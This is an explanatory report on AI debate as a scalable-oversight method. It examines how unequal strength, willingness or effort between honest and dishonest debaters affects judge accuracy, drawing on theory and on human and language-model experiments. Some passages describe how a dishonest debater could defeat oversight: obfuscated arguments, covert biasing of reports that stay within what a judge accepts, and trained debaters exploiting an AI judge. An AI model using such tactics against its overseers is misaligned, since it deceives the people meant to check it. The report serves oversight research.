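# Unequal debaters in AI debate: when the honest and dishonest sides differ in strength, willingness or effort

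## What a debate experiment measures, and why equal debaters matter

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever has to check its work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, follows the argument and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

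Researchers call the underlying problem *scalable oversight*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources. Developers currently rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how far human supervision can go. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and can recognise success in others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person may be unable to judge even a finished answer because its flaw is too subtle to spot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs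 from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

### The game and its premise

In the original game, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's.

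The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge can decide without seeing a full list of each place's merits, because each debater has every reason to raise the point that most weakens the other's case.

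Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why one line of argument should be enough. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end, and that one game is evidence about the move. The comparison also shows why equal debaters matter. If the two players are about equally strong, the result is evidence about the position they started from. If one is far stronger, or the other has stopped trying, the result mostly reflects that difference between the players.

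The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth, and developers could train a model by *self-play*, having copies of it debate each other and rewarding whichever copy wins over the judge. This training would produce honesty without anyone having to know the right answers. Irving and colleagues say the claim is empirical and could hold in one setting and fail in another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the assumption slightly differently, saying that it is easier to tell the truth than to lie. It asks whether this holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

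In Irving's original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, the experimenters instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This report calls them the honest and the dishonest debater, but these names describe only the assignment. A debater told to argue for the true answer need not believe it, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) observes.

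Irving and colleagues also fixed the sides in their own small experiment, reasoning that if the honest player wins against any liar, however strong, then honesty is the best strategy and a system trained to play well would end up honest. Their judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from a handful of pixels. Two programs each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were picked at random. Both programs ran the same search for good moves with full access to the judge. The experimenters also tried all nine possible false digits for every image and counted a win for the liar if any one of them worked. Nothing held the liar back, which is harder to ensure in experiments with people and language models.

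### The standard test bed

Debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters, but in 2018 few AI systems could outdo a person at anything worth debating. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that their extra knowledge substitutes for better reasoning. The best-known later experiments do this with a reading test.

The test is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had writers read each passage in full, about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) on average, before writing questions on it. Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions. For debate, researchers keep only harder questions, which most readers missed with 45 seconds to skim the text and every reader with unlimited time got right. They use old science-fiction stories so that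 the judge can't rely on general knowledge. Of the four answers to each question, they keep the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges started out almost undecided in 91% of cases, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Both debaters can read the story, but the judge can't. Debaters may quote short passages, and the software marks a quote as verified if it matches the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) told judges to trust only verified quotes. They admit that without such a rule, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

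The rounds differ a little between studies. Michael and colleagues had the two debaters write their opening statements at the same time and then take turns, while the judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer, and chose when to stop. The judge lost a small part of the score for every extra round. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, in which both debaters simultaneously wrote arguments of at most 150 words. Both studies measure *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer.

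Debate is usually compared with *consultancy* to test whether it helps. In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, the wrong one half of the time, while the judge questions it. The consultant gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces an unreliable expert whom nobody contradicts. Consultancy may be too easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both protocols on nine tasks and called consultancy a weak baseline because it forces the adviser to be wrong half of the time. They would count it as stronger evidence if debate clearly beat a judge who answers alone.

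In 2023, with human debaters and judges, Michael and colleagues reported 84% judge accuracy for debate against 74% for consultancy. In 2024, with language models as debaters, Khan and colleagues reported 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges, compared with 48% and 60% for model and human judges who saw only the question and the two answers. Both results are now dated. The 2024 debaters ran on models such as GPT-4-Turbo, several generations behind those of 2026, and researchers have since moved on to other topics and to training models through debate. But debate's good reputation came from these figures, so they are the claims to test.

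### Four reasons why the correct side might win

An accuracy of 84% or 88% means the honest debater won that often. It does not show why, and there are at least four possible reasons, which can all apply in the same experiment.

The facts may favour the correct answer. The story contains a passage that settles the matter, or the lie contradicts something on another page, and a competent opponent finds it. The premise about lying and refuting describes this effect, and it is the only one of the four that can support the case for debate. The reading test provides some evidence for it. When Khan and colleagues let debaters present only quotes, judges did much better than when debaters could also argue in their own words, and they did worst when debaters could argue without quotes. We would expect that pattern if the text itself tends to support the correct answer.

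The dishonest debater may also be unwilling to lie, or have had no practice at it. Developers put language models through *safety training*, fine-tuning that makes them helpful, harmless and honest, and then experimenters ask the same models to defend something false. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede, by admitting or hinting that it was wrong. They used the best distractor partly to make this rarer, since a tempting wrong answer is easier to defend. The problem persists with newer models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and required each debater to stick to a consistent line, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. Irving and colleagues expected that human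 debaters might also lean towards the truth.

A third possibility is a *skill gap*, where the honest debater is the better persuader. Suppose a debater wins 80% of debates whichever side they take, so the truth of their answer has no effect on the result. Against the same opponents, the judge will be right 80% of the time if this debater always argues for the correct answer, and 20% of the time if they always argue for the wrong one.

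Debaters can also differ in effort. A person assigned an answer that looks hopeless may spend less time defending it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily, which could have raised the accuracy they report. For models, effort is largely the amount of computation used. In one common technique, *best-of-N*, the model writes N arguments and the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive is kept. Both sides had sixteen tries in the 2024 headline experiments. If one side had sixteen and the other had one, the result would partly reflect the difference in computation.

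Differences in skill or effort can also favor the dishonest side, so an unequal match does not always make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong, and the most frequent cause they identified, found in 67% of these debates, was the honest debater's poor choice of quotes.

To correct for some of these inequalities, experimenters usually have copies of the same model argue both sides, or have each debater argue both sides of a question in turn and average the results. This cancels out general gaps in skill and differences in computation. Khan and colleagues, for example, define judge accuracy as a judge's accuracy over a match between two copies of one model. But if safety training has left that model good at defending what is true and poor at defending what is false, the copy assigned the true answer still has an advantage.

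### Two experiments that both report 80%

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Take two experiments of 1,000 debates each, with copies of one model on both sides.

In experiment A, the dishonest debater argues as hard as it can in every debate. The judge picks the correct answer in 800 of them because the facts support that answer and the honest debater can show this.

In experiment B the dishonest debater concedes in 600 debates. The judge notices every time and is right in all 600. In the other 400 the dishonest debater argues its side, and the judge does no better than chance, getting 200 right. The total number of correct judgments is again 800.

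Judge accuracy is 80% in both experiments. If the dishonest debater stops conceding, accuracy in experiment A doesn't change, because that experiment had no concessions. In experiment B, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, if the judge does as badly on the formerly conceded questions as on the rest.

If the dishonest debater concedes in a share *c* of debates and the judge's accuracy in the rest is *a*, reported accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*. With reported accuracy fixed at 80%, solving for *a* gives the following values.

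| Share of debates with a concession | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in contested debates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 67% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 33% |

If the dishonest debater concedes 20% of debates, the judge's accuracy on the rest is 75%, and a five-point difference wouldn't change anyone's mind about debate. In the last row, the dishonest debater wins two out of every three debates it contests, yet the experiment still looks like a success. Khan and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the model concedes every time it has the wrong answer. The judge then scores 100%, but the protocol is useless on questions where the model doesn't know which answer is correct.

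The fall from 80% to 50% in experiment B is probably too steep, though. Models presumably concede most often where the wrong answer is hardest to defend, so a dishonest debater who argues those questions should lose a larger share of them than of the others. If the judge got 75% of the formerly conceded debates right, experiment B would end up at 65%. So we can't tell how good the protocol is from the concession count alone. We also need to see how the judge does when the debater argues those questions in earnest.

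If debate becomes a training method, dishonest debaters will probably soon stop conceding. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory gives guarantees only for debaters trained to play their best, whereas their own experiments, like the earlier ones with models that they follow, only prompt existing models to take part. A prompted model gains nothing by winning with a wrong answer, but a model in training is rewarded for each such win and gets nothing for conceding. What trained debaters do instead may be worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports on training with an AI judge, predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

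Experiments A and B still give the same result when each model argues both sides. The usual measure is the *truth advantage*, which is how much more often a debater wins when arguing for the correct answer than when arguing for the wrong one. In both experiments, the model wins 80% of its debates with the correct answer and 20% with the wrong one, a truth advantage of 60 points.

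## What the theory assumes about the two sides' strength

In experiments A and B, the result depended on how hard the dishonest debater tried. The original mathematical case for debate does not address this, because it assumes that both sides play as well as possible. Theorists have since worked out what happens when the debaters have limited computation, and which side can be weaker without debate failing.

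### The argument from optimal play

Irving and colleagues base their case on optimal play in the zero-sum game, meaning that each player's moves do as well as possible against the best replies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The researchers hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

To see how far a limited judge could get, they replace the human with a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can answer the questions in a class that computer scientists call P. If one debater can hand H a piece of evidence *x*, H can also settle the questions in NP, where checking a proposed solution is quick even if finding one is slow. If a second debater can then reply with *y*, H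 can settle any claim *q* that is true exactly when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Alice wins if Bob has no reply that defeats her *x*; otherwise Bob wins. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow with the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge program with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

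The proof needs strong debaters wherever a claim contains "there is" or "for every". If Alice's claim is true, some *x* survives every reply, and she has to find it. If her claim is false, some reply defeats any *x* she offers, and Bob has to find that reply. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters unlimited computation, so neither misses a winning move.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows what happens when a debater makes a false claim. Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split the range and give a count for each half, so she claims four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob points to the second half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15, and after further splits to 14 and 15, then to the number 15 alone,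 which Alice has to call prime. The judge, who has only added small numbers so far, checks that 15 is 3 × 5 and declares Bob the winner.

If Bob can't count primes and guesses which half is wrong, he has to guess correctly four times in a row, which happens once in 16 debates. After any wrong guess, he is disputing a range that Alice described truthfully, and she wins. For the primes up to a million, he has to guess correctly about 20 times, and his chance of winning falls to about one in a million. The verdict is then almost always wrong, even though the judge makes no mistakes.

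The proof requires an honest debater who never misses a winning move, but the liar can be arbitrarily strong, so the two need not be equal. Since no real system plays perfectly, equality serves as a substitute. Irving and colleagues write that the debaters should be "approximately matched in strength", because an Alice who is too strong may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play guarantees such a match, but two copies of a model that can't count primes are also perfectly matched, and Bob would usually fail to refute Alice's answer of seven.

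*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) acknowledges the gap between optimal and real play. It expresses the hope that debaters near an equilibrium would still try to be honest and only miss some arguments, but calls this "far from a solid argument". Training might also fail to settle at an equilibrium. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, so that one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formally analysing it. Its own analysis also concerns superintelligent debaters.

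We can therefore infer very little about a particular pair of debaters from a theorem about equilibrium. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, but knowing this doesn't help predict a game between two six-year-olds. The theorem also doesn't show how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the debaters get worse. In one respect the theorem is broader than an experiment, because it covers every strategy a liar might use, while an experiment tests the honest debater against one particular liar.

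### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to beat an equally strong honest one. They came across it while running debates between people on physics questions. The dishonest debater makes a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false. The argument must therefore contain a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

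A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to do something close to factoring the number.

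They also give a recipe for building such arguments in logic, and adding some numbers to it shows how lopsided the work becomes. The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The dishonest debater then defends each step in the same way with a new statement, which gives four steps with one mistake among them. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and 1,023 are true.

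Suppose the honest debater can thoroughly examine only 50 of these steps. The chance that the false step is among them is 50/1,024, or about 5%. The honest debater would have to examine 512 steps to have an even chance of finding it. The judge learns almost nothing from a failed search, because a flawed argument would pass about 95% of the time and a sound one always would. A judge who initially saw a 50% chance of a mistake should lower that to about 49% if the debater finds none in 50 steps.

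The dishonest debater has little work to do, because it only has to split the step under discussion. An argument of 1,024 steps takes ten splits along the path the debate follows, and an eleventh split doubles the honest debater's search. The two debaters can be copies of the same model with the same computing budget, and the honest one still loses because its job is harder.

A judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a long, sound argument has a mistake somewhere in it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might not be fooled in the RSA case, where the honest debater's proof is visibly easier to check. But for all of the physics questions they were studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones. They are less sure how much obfuscation adds in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater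 can already be vague or change the subject.

They concluded that the earlier hope was too optimistic. If the honest debater's computation is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that a debater could verify within that limit. In complexity terms, the problems debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with a proof short enough to write out and check. They described two kinds of argument that a judge could still rely on: those short enough that a search would find any flaw, and those robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. The later protocols build on these exceptions.

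### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses short arguments. In the simplest version of its protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a 1,024-step argument, Bob would go through every step and the judge would check one. Either debater can also question fresh copies of the other, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

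In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computation, because no amount of computation can make a false step true once it is written down. The honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, where *T* is the number of steps in the full computation. This is slightly more than it takes to work through the problem once. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

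An extended version of the theorem allows for noise in human judgement. In one example, the debaters review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, saying there is a three-in-four chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest side's work and the number of human judgements both grow with *K*², where *K* measures how much small changes in individual human judgements can shift the final answer. The judge saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 32 for a 1,024-step argument. The honest side is also guaranteed only a three-in-five chance of winning, so developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

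The liar can be arbitrarily strong, but the honest debater must meet two demanding conditions. It must be able to write out or check a complete argument that a person could verify by reading all of it. It must also predict human judgement very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit may be too much to assume of AI systems. The theorem doesn't cover an expert who knows the answer from long experience but couldn't spell out every step.

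### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, don't require the full argument. In their protocol, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward is larger the further off he was.

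An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, one of them false, with neither debater able to tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she uses another obfuscated argument at the next level, he is off by at most 0.01, so she earns almost nothing and Bob never has to find the flaw.

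Under the theorem, an honest prover can beat an estimator of any size if she can correctly answer every subquestion her argument raises and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Suppose that two thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority could change, so the claim that most studies find the drug works is quite stable. An argument in which all 1,024 steps must hold is very unstable.

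An honest estimator needs no stable argument, but it needs more computation than the prover. How much more depends on *q*, the number of subclaims in each split, because the bound includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice has to work with just a few subclaims at a time. The bound is a sufficient amount of computation, and a real estimator might manage with less. Still, the theorem gives no guarantee for an estimator facing a prover with far more computation.

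The guarantee for the estimator also holds only on average over many questions, and only when the debaters play in a particular order. Alice must choose her strategy first, and Bob then has a reply that works against it. Game theorists call the resulting equilibrium a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem in 2026 after finding an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. Researchers have since tried the protocol in training, as a later section describes.

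This protocol rejects some correct arguments, a deliberate choice to err on the side of safety. A prover who is right but has only an unstable argument will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a liar.

### A weaker honest side that checks at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stable arguments but doesn't require Bob to out-compute Alice. When Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes or continue the debate on a subclaim he picks at random.

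One example is the claim that most papers in a field support some statement. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it and she is lying about the majority, she must have falsely counted at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from her two thirds, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If she claims exactly 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He wins instead by pointing out that her argument is fragile.

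If the one-in-four chance holds at each of three levels of splitting, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lying Alice in each debate. An honest Alice never gets caught, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single failure. Over 200 debates, a lying Alice has about a 96% chance of failing at least once. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean looking at almost a million endpoints.

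For each individual question, honesty is now a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Alice still has to know the answers to her own subquestions, but Bob only has to understand how her argument fits together.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that a human judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If a judge made a random error in one check out of a hundred, an honest Alice would get through all 200 repeats only about 13% of the time.

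Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs about as many answers as theirs to find a flaw. In the obfuscated argument, each split has two parts that must both be true, so Bob's chance of finding the flaw halves at each of the ten levels, and he needs on the order of 1,024 checks even with the best protocol of this type. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, which removes the question of matching two debaters.

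| Protocol | What the honest side needs | How strong the liar can be |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Unlimited computation | Unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Time to go through the complete written argument, and accurate predictions of human judgement | Unlimited |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | A stable argument, and answers to all its subquestions | Unlimited |
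| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | Somewhat more computation than the prover | Weaker than the estimator |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, 2026 | A stable argument and its answers (Alice), or many repeated debates (Bob) | Unlimited |

Strength in this table means computation. Debaters in experiments also differ in other ways, such as how persuasive they are and whether they are willing to argue for something false. The theorems leave out these differences because their judge gives the same answers however eloquently a debater argues. We can therefore use the theorems to work out when a dishonest debater with more computing power is harmless, but not when a more persuasive one is.

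### Learning to play well, and using the slack

Even when a winning strategy exists, debaters still have to learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly analyses debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, debaters start without this knowledge and debate one question after another, seeing only the verdicts, not the correct answers. The researchers count how often the first debater proposes a wrong answer.

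They construct cases in which two debaters who try to beat each other can never learn to answer correctly, while two who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. They also look at judges who sometimes err. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead a good learner to make about *k* extra mistakes, plus a smaller amount. In debate, there are problems where the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge and at least on the order of *d* × *k* when the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. With *d* = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These are deliberately constructed worst cases and don't show that typical training behaves this way, but they do show that we can't assume debaters in training will end up near the equilibrium that the other theorems describe.

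A debater can also pursue a hidden aim even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater often has many true arguments that would win, and can choose and frame them to serve that aim. The paper studies this in doubly-efficient debate with noisy human judgement, where Alice has to state a probability at each step and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. She can shade her estimates slightly, always in the direction that hints at some hypothesis unrelated to the question. Each hint is too small to make her lose the debate, but the total information she passes to the judge can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

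In this model, small biases do not change Alice's chance of winning, and more computing resources widen the range of biases she can get away with. The biased debater can be the honest one, with the correct answer and reports that all pass inspection, so judge accuracy would not reveal the bias. The paper proposes having the opponent check for discrepancies that persist over a run of recent rounds as well as within each round. This narrows the range of biases open to Alice but gives the judge more work, and it limits only the strategy studied in the paper.

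## Debates between people of differing skill and effort

Human debaters differ in how well they argue, how closely they read, and how hard they try when assigned a wrong answer. Their advantage as test subjects is that they have had no safety training, so if they lose when defending wrong answers, safety training can't be the reason.

### The 2023 experiment

From February to August 2023, Michael and colleagues ran debates on the reading test with 19 New York University employees, who served as both debaters and judges. The group was strong overall, but its members differed in experience. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the project, the researchers hired half of the team. Six more came from the research group, three of whom had debated competitively, and the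 last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so a final probability of 50% scored −1 and one of 1% scored −6.6. This gave a losing debater good reason to keep trying. The loser gained 2.3 points if the judge finished at 5% instead of 1%, while the winner gained only 0.06 points if the judge finished at 99% instead of 95%. Judges lost points for long debates, but debaters did not, because the researchers worried that a debater who expected to lose might argue badly to end the debate sooner.

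Three leaderboards ranked people separately as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, so dishonest debaters competed for rank only with each other. The judges' hourly pay didn't depend on their scores, so their only incentives to be careful were the leaderboard and their own interest.

Dishonest debaters often took longer than honest ones to write their speeches, so by that measure they often seem to have tried harder. The judge saw new speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. Otherwise, the judge might have guessed from the delay who was lying.

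Judges reached the correct verdict in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. If the two methods were equally good, a gap in accuracy at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The percentages correspond to about 130 correct verdicts in the debates and 71 in the consultancies, which give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly zero to 21 points. If one more debate had gone to the dishonest side, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

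The researchers also didn't run debate and consultancy side by side. They didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed over time. By June the judges had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to question a consultant, which may have favoured debate. The difference between the methods remained just significant (p = 0.0487) when the researchers adjusted for who was judging, but they did not adjust for who was debating.

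The consultancies do show that these people could lie well. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters from the same pool won only 16% of their debates. Since about half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest consultants convinced the judge about 88% of the time. Honest debaters, who faced an opponent, did so 84% of the time, so the whole advantage of debate in this experiment came from catching liars more often. GPT-4 was a much poorer liar as a consultant, as the next section describes.

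One question that the researchers tested under both methods shows how this happened. In a spy story, a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans, and the judge had to decide whether he wanted scapegoats (correct) or to make trouble for the Americans (wrong). The dishonest consultant kept returning to a line in which Pashkov says he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge repeatedly asked for more evidence, and asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant admitted that the police had caught the Cubans with weapons, but left out how that came about. After eleven speeches, the judge settled on the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

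In the debate, the judge also leaned towards the wrong answer at first, by 70% to 30%. Then the honest debater quoted passages showing that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and by the third round the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer. The researchers picked this example for its clear contrast, so it isn't typical.

### The mistakes behind the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues then went through the debates and consultancies that judges got wrong and tagged each with the mistakes they found. A debate could have several tags. The most common tags for debates, and a few others, were as follows.

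| What went wrong | Share of wrong debates | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't present important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 3 |
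| Honest debater said something false and was exposed | 8% | 2 |

The numbers in the last column are inferred. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates leaves about 24 wrong verdicts, and every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 24. The 46% that makes the honest side look careless therefore represents about eleven debates. The four researchers who did the tagging had also debated and judged in the experiment.

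The honest side said something false in some debates, including one about a story called *Stalemate in Space*. The correct answer was that an officer trusted the heroine because she had fooled him. The debater defending it falsely claimed that another woman had shot the heroine's father. The opponent quoted passages that placed only the heroine and the officer on the balcony, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer. The researchers hadn't told debaters which strategies they could use, and this debater had decided that a lie would help.

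The researchers find the 46% encouraging. Honest debaters should win some of the debates they lost if they use the evidence better, so debate should improve as debaters do. If better evidence had reversed all eleven verdicts, accuracy would have been 92%. The researchers estimate that the highest possible accuracy is 92.5%, because some of the test's official answers are disputable or wrong.

The researchers looked for mistakes only in debates that the honest side lost, so they would find many mistakes by honest debaters and few by dishonest ones. A dishonest debater who overlooked a winning argument would normally lose, and the judge's verdict would then be correct. Such mistakes would be among the 130 correct verdicts, which the researchers didn't tag.

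A small number of missed opportunities by dishonest debaters would change the conclusion. Suppose the dishonest debater missed something that would have won in eleven of those 130 debates, or about one in twelve. If both sides stopped making such mistakes, the gains and losses would cancel and accuracy would stay at 84%. If there were thirty such debates, accuracy would fall to 72%. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that better debaters would also be better liars and that only further experiments can show the net effect.

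The judges' mistakes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Six wrong verdicts came after a single round, and the researchers suggest making judges wait for another. This is sensible, but how much it would help depends on how many correct verdicts also came after a single round. If a quarter of them did, stopping early would not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues' count of poor quotes by honest debaters has the same limitation, since it also comes only from debates the honest side lost.

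Tagging the correct verdicts as well would help, but it would be harder. A reader can find an honest debater's mistake by checking the story for a quote the debater should have used. To find a dishonest debater's mistake, the reader has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have answered it. The researchers say this is why they can't easily tell how well the dishonest side debated.

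After every debate, whatever the verdict, they surveyed both debaters, asking them to rate on a five-point scale how good the story's evidence was for each answer and how well each side had used it. Comparing the honest and dishonest ratings across all 154 debates would at least avoid the selection problem, though debaters may be poor judges of lies that neither of them thought of.

### Did the dishonest debaters give up?

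Michael and colleagues think their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies, besides giving up too easily.

In one of the randomly chosen debates they printed, the dishonest debater plainly did give up. The question was about the population of a planet. After the first round, the judge gave the dishonest debater's answer a 25% chance. The debater's entire next speech was "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge then lowered this to 1%, which took the debater's score from −2 to −6.6. The judge also complained that the debate had dragged on. A new honest debater had taken over partway through and had just told the judge that it was a "free round".

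In another of the random debates, the dishonest debater kept arguing a hopeless position. The correct answer, that asteroids below a certain size belong to whoever is on them, appears almost word for word in the story, and the honest debater quoted the line in the opening speech. The dishonest debater spent two more rounds claiming that the character who says this was lying to avoid a marriage, but never found a quote to support the claim. The judge ended 99% confident in the correct answer. More effort probably wouldn't have helped the dishonest debater.

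The 84% is a fair measure of how much the facts help if most of the dishonest side's losses were like the asteroid debate, but it is too high if many were like the planet debate. Two transcripts aren't enough to show which is more common, but someone could sort all 154 debates by whether the dishonest debater was still making an argument at the end.

The participants' training may also have helped the honest side. The researchers held regular feedback sessions about debates that had gone wrong, so they would seldom have discussed a debate in which the dishonest debater missed a promising lie and lost. This probably had little effect on the debates between people, because by then the participants were experienced and the sessions mostly dealt with consultancies and AI debaters.

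### Experiments that found less

A team at OpenAI had already tried to make debate work with people in late 2019, but the account of that work in Barnes and Christiano's *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) is much less encouraging. The questions came from a book of counterintuitive physics puzzles. One was whether the water level in a glass rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts in it. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

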